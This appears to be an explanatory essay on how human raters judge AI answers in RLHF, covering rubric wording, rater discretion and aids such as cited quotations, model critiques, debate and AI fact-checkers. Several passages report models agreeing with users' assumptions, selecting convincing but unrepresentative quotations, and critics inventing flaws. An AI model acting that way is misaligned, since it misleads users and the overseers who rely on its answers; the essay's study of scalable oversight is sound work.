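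The experiment doesn't show how often a company's rubric would have this effect by accident. The researchers chose the values to make the effect as visible as possible, and when they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, some of the gaps were negative. They also used only one small model. Still, the result is a good reason to read a rubric's full text, since a developer who saw only the heading "supportiveness" would have had no reason to object.

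Some of the wording in the instructions fits only some situations. The rubric for user-centricity gave credit for treating the user as "the authority on their own situation". That suits facts only the user knows, such as when a tenant moved out, but not a tenant's opinion of tenancy law.

### What the instructions leave to the rater

Raters have to interpret their instructions, however detailed they are. The InstructGPT excerpt ends by telling labelers to use their best judgment. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges in court. In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Three raters may all want the reply to be accurate, refer the user to experts and reduce anxiety, but they will prefer different replies if they rank these aims differently.

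To measure raters' discretion, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of replies on 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. For each principle, GPT-4o decided which reply fitted it better, or whether neither did. The pairs came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, so a rater would have had to decide which principle mattered more. In the remaining pairs, either the principles that applied all favored the same reply or none favored either.

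When the principles did favor one reply, human raters chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too harsh. The 21 principles came from a different project, and Anthropic had simply asked its raters which reply was more harmful. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. And by their definition, one principle is enough for a "consensus" if the other 20 don't apply.

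Raters' choices when principles conflict are more informative. The HH-RLHF raters gave highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. That ranking suits a task about harm, but no principle took priority every time. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that every such choice is an act of interpretation. If raters repeatedly favor helpfulness over a competing principle, then helpfulness has priority in practice, even if the official list doesn't rank the two.

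Raters' priorities may also get lost in training. Buyl and colleagues compared how humans and models ranked the principles. Two reward models trained on the HH-RLHF labels ordered about 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. The language models trained against those reward models differed from the raters on 71% and 44% of the pairs, slightly more than before that training. The team measured this by asking each model which of two replies was better, but small models may be bad at that task, so the result doesn't show which principles would guide the answers they write.

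A rater's discretion is harder to review than a judge's. A judge usually has to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. A rater's choice goes into the training data without an explanation, and the model may repeat that judgment in millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues recommend that datasets record the reasons for discretionary choices. Writing these reasons would take raters more time, but a developer could require them only for the minority of pairs where principles conflict.

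### Whose standard is it?

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT is aligned partly to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the labeling instructions. They also chose labelers partly for agreeing with them, so the labelers' later agreement is weak evidence that the researchers' standard was right for users.

Detailed instructions raise a practical worry about paternalism, because they can replace the user's view with the company's. A company has its own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. If it tells raters to mark down any legal advice that carries a risk, they may prefer replies that send every tenant to a lawyer. Such replies protect the company but are little use to a tenant whose deposit is smaller than the lawyer's fee. A company that mainly wants users to return might prefer something like the supportiveness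 rubric.

Removing the instructions would leave the decision to the rater's own idea of helpfulness rather than restore the user's view. Outsiders can't read or dispute that idea, but they can object to specific points in written instructions if the company publishes them. Public documents like the Model Spec only partly allow this, because the rubrics that raters and judges use may be worded differently.

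Companies can also let other people help write the standard. The 21 principles in Buyl and colleagues' study came from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered principles from members of the public. Public input makes the source of the rules fairer, but the rules are still general. A public panel can agree that assistants should be honest about risks without knowing how much one man has saved or how badly he wants to leave his job.

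As with the bakery, informing the user is easier to defend than deciding for him, and a company can limit its instructions to how an answer informs him. A rater could check whether the reply mentions the fact most likely to change his decision, separates known facts from guesses, and asks for important missing information. For the café, that would favor a reply that points out the 60 customers a day and still helps with the opening speech if he wants to go ahead. The rater would still have to spot the problem. Comparing 60 customers with a village of 900 takes only common sense, but she could follow every instruction and miss a flaw in how the plan handled sales tax.

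## Can raters be helped to judge answers they cannot check alone?

A rater who knows nothing about sales tax could look up the rules before judging the café owner's plan, but that might take an hour, and she may have only a few minutes. Developers have tried to shorten the job by giving raters quotations from sources, written criticism of an answer, or a debate between two models. They can also pay for more expertise and time.

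### Answers that quote their sources

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt by OpenAI to help raters check answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser, save passages, and write an answer that cited them. Raters then compared pairs of answers, judging whether trustworthy sources backed the claims without researching the subject themselves. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. In most comparisons, raters could choose whether to mark each claim separately, and only their final choice between the two answers was used in training.

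The team collected about 21,500 comparisons and trained a reward model on most of them. The reward model then picked the best of 64 attempts by the largest WebGPT model, and 56% of the time people preferred that answer to one a human had written using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, a higher share than any version of GPT-3 tested. But WebGPT could search the web and GPT-3 couldn't, so the difference doesn't show that references improved the ratings. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labelers did without references, though the two tasks differ.

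In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe GopherCite, a DeepMind system that had to support each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true. On 115 factual questions, a version trained only to imitate good examples gave plausible and supported answers 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the raters' preferences raised this to 61%, and using the reward model to pick the best of 64 attempts by the imitation-trained version raised it to 80%.

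On TruthfulQA, however, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that a true answer would have been hard to support, because hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. The original Gopher model scored higher on truth, at 31%, but only because it gave more non-answers, which count as true on this test.

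Quotations can also be accurate but unrepresentative. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if most of the evidence contradicts them. In the tenant's case, a quotation from tenancy law would let a rater without legal training check part of answer A, but she still wouldn't know whether the next paragraph of the law made an exception for leases like his.

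Neither project's main results include a model trained on ratings of the same answers without references. That comparison would show how much the references improved the training.

### Critiques written by a model

A model can also point out possible flaws for the rater to check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries of stories and articles. They asked labelers to write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and to record what it was. Other labelers then looked for flaws, alone or with eight critiques from a model.

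Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques, without taking much longer. The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether each criticism was valid. Valid criticisms rose from an average of 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. The share that were valid hardly changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it, so invalid criticisms must also have risen, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

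An improvement of that size could change which answers win. In the earlier example, a rater picks a confident wrong answer over a correct one 80% of the time unless she spots the error. If she spots 27% of errors, the wrong answer wins 58% of comparisons, and if she spots 45%, it wins 44%. But Saunders and colleagues didn't measure choices between answers. They first tried a comparison task and found it harder to work with.

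OpenAI later trained CriticGPT to critique computer code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and then rated several critiques of each program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers used these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

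CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though these contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's own reviews. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

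The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases said that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that it had criticized. Some contractors may also have believed problems that the critic invented.

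Invented flaws can cancel out much of the benefit. Suppose critiques help the rater in the example spot 45% of real errors, but also make her believe in a flaw in the correct answer 20% of the time. If she finds a flaw in only one answer, she picks the other. If she finds flaws in both or neither, she picks the confident answer 80% of the time, as before. The wrong answer then wins with probability

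0.55 × 0.20 + 0.80 × (0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.20) = 0.53

or more than half the time again.

McAleese and colleagues found that when critics list more problems, they catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers don't know which balance would produce the best assistant, because finding out would require a separate round of labeling and training for each setting.

### Two models arguing

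A rater may not be able to tell whether a critique is right, particularly if she can't see the material it describes. In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with hard questions about a text the judge hadn't read. The debaters had the text and could show the judge short quotations from it. In the alternative, called consultancy, the judge heard from only one expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

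Debate helped judges find the right answer more reliably than consultancy did. In consultancies between people, 52% of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted. In debates between people, 46% of the errors came from mistakes by the debater arguing for the right answer. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve, and consultancy to get worse, as debaters and consultants become more skilled. Their comparison of human debaters with less skilled AI debaters fits this expectation. So does a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues. According to McAleese and colleagues, it found that judges were more accurate when the AI debaters were more persuasive.

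The format of the help seems to matter a good deal. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2022 studies in which one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In the paper's own experiment at Google DeepMind, raters saw one AI report arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. This didn't make the raters' judgments more accurate. The reports were very long, so raters may have ignored them, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

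All of these tests used questions with a known right answer. A debate could settle whether the law lets a landlord charge for repainting, but it might not settle whether a firm letter or a warning would serve the tenant better, because that depends partly on his lease, which neither debater has read.

### Evidence or a verdict?

Jain and colleagues' main experiment compared nine ways of helping raters check facts. The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had already labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict.

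The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. A developer could therefore accept the AI's confident verdicts and send the other sentences to people. Combining them this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, although the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, which probably inflates the gain slightly.

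They then tested different kinds of help on the 280 difficult sentences. Only one helped significantly. Raters who saw the AI's search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. (The paper's own breakdown of the unaided raters' results implies a figure nearer 67%.)

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% without help to 86% when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, even though they had been warned that it could make mistakes. Raters who saw only the evidence did better than unaided raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

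*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem in an earlier experiment with 80 crowdworkers, which compared a model's explanations with a search engine as aids to fact-checking. People relied too heavily on the explanations when these were wrong, and the researchers caution against using them instead of reading the sources. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving raters AI help, but warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Developers would then be paying a human rater to repeat the AI's judgment.

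In a later round, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who had the quotations and combined the raters' majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, with about 29% fewer wrong labels than the AI produced alone. Many of these raters had taken part before, though, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Fewer wrong labels should generally produce a better model, unless the remaining mistakes all favor convincing answers. Saunders et al., McAleese et al. and Jain et al. all measured people's judgments, but none trained one assistant on aided labels and another on unaided labels to compare them. McAleese et al. call this comparison the ideal test but considered it too expensive.

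### More time, practice and expertise

Practice may help more than any of these aids. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, individuals without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the AI's full report, with its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate.

Raters in the later round may also have worked more slowly. They averaged 13 sentences an hour, compared with about 25 in the first round, though the later figure includes people who had AI reports to read. The experiment can't separate the effects of practice, extra time, and weaker raters dropping out.

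Careful checking takes a lot of rater time. A WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes, and most of the raters had a university degree. At that rate, the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF would take about 19,700 hours, or ten people working full-time for a year. If raters spent 50 minutes on each answer, as CriticGPT's human reviewers did, comparing the same number of pairs would take nearly 200,000 hours. A developer could reserve that level of care for answers where a mistake would have serious consequences, or where an AI fact-checker gives an uncertain result.

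Experience and time don't guarantee a good review either. McAleese and colleagues think their contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote short reviews, and partly because some didn't know the software libraries involved. A specialist in those libraries might have done much better. Similarly, a housing lawyer might judge an answer about a rental deposit much better than a generally well-educated rater would.

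### What a fact-check can miss

An AI fact-checker could confirm every sentence of the diet plan for Aisha, the teenager recovering from anorexia, and the plan would still be dangerous for her. A critic might do better by pointing out that the answer should have asked about eating disorders first. The rater could then prefer an answer that asks, but she still wouldn't know whether this user had a history of them.

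Checking sources also doesn't remove a preference for agreement. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question and seemed to be influenced by its stance, which could reinforce what users already believed. For example, when asked about making wishes, it said that the power of thought could make them come true and cited a web page. A reply that sides with the tenant could likewise quote only the passages of tenancy law that favor him. Each claim would pass a check against its source, and a rater who already preferred the friendlier answer would have references to justify her choice.

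Critics might inherit the same preference, because they too can learn from raters' approval. CriticGPT's training partly avoided this by using planted bugs, which gave contractors something definite to look for. A developer could similarly ask contractors to add undeserved praise to good replies, then train a critic to find it. That would work best for obvious cases, such as praise for the café owner's plan. It would be harder with the tenant, because neither the contractors nor the critic could tell whether he was right.
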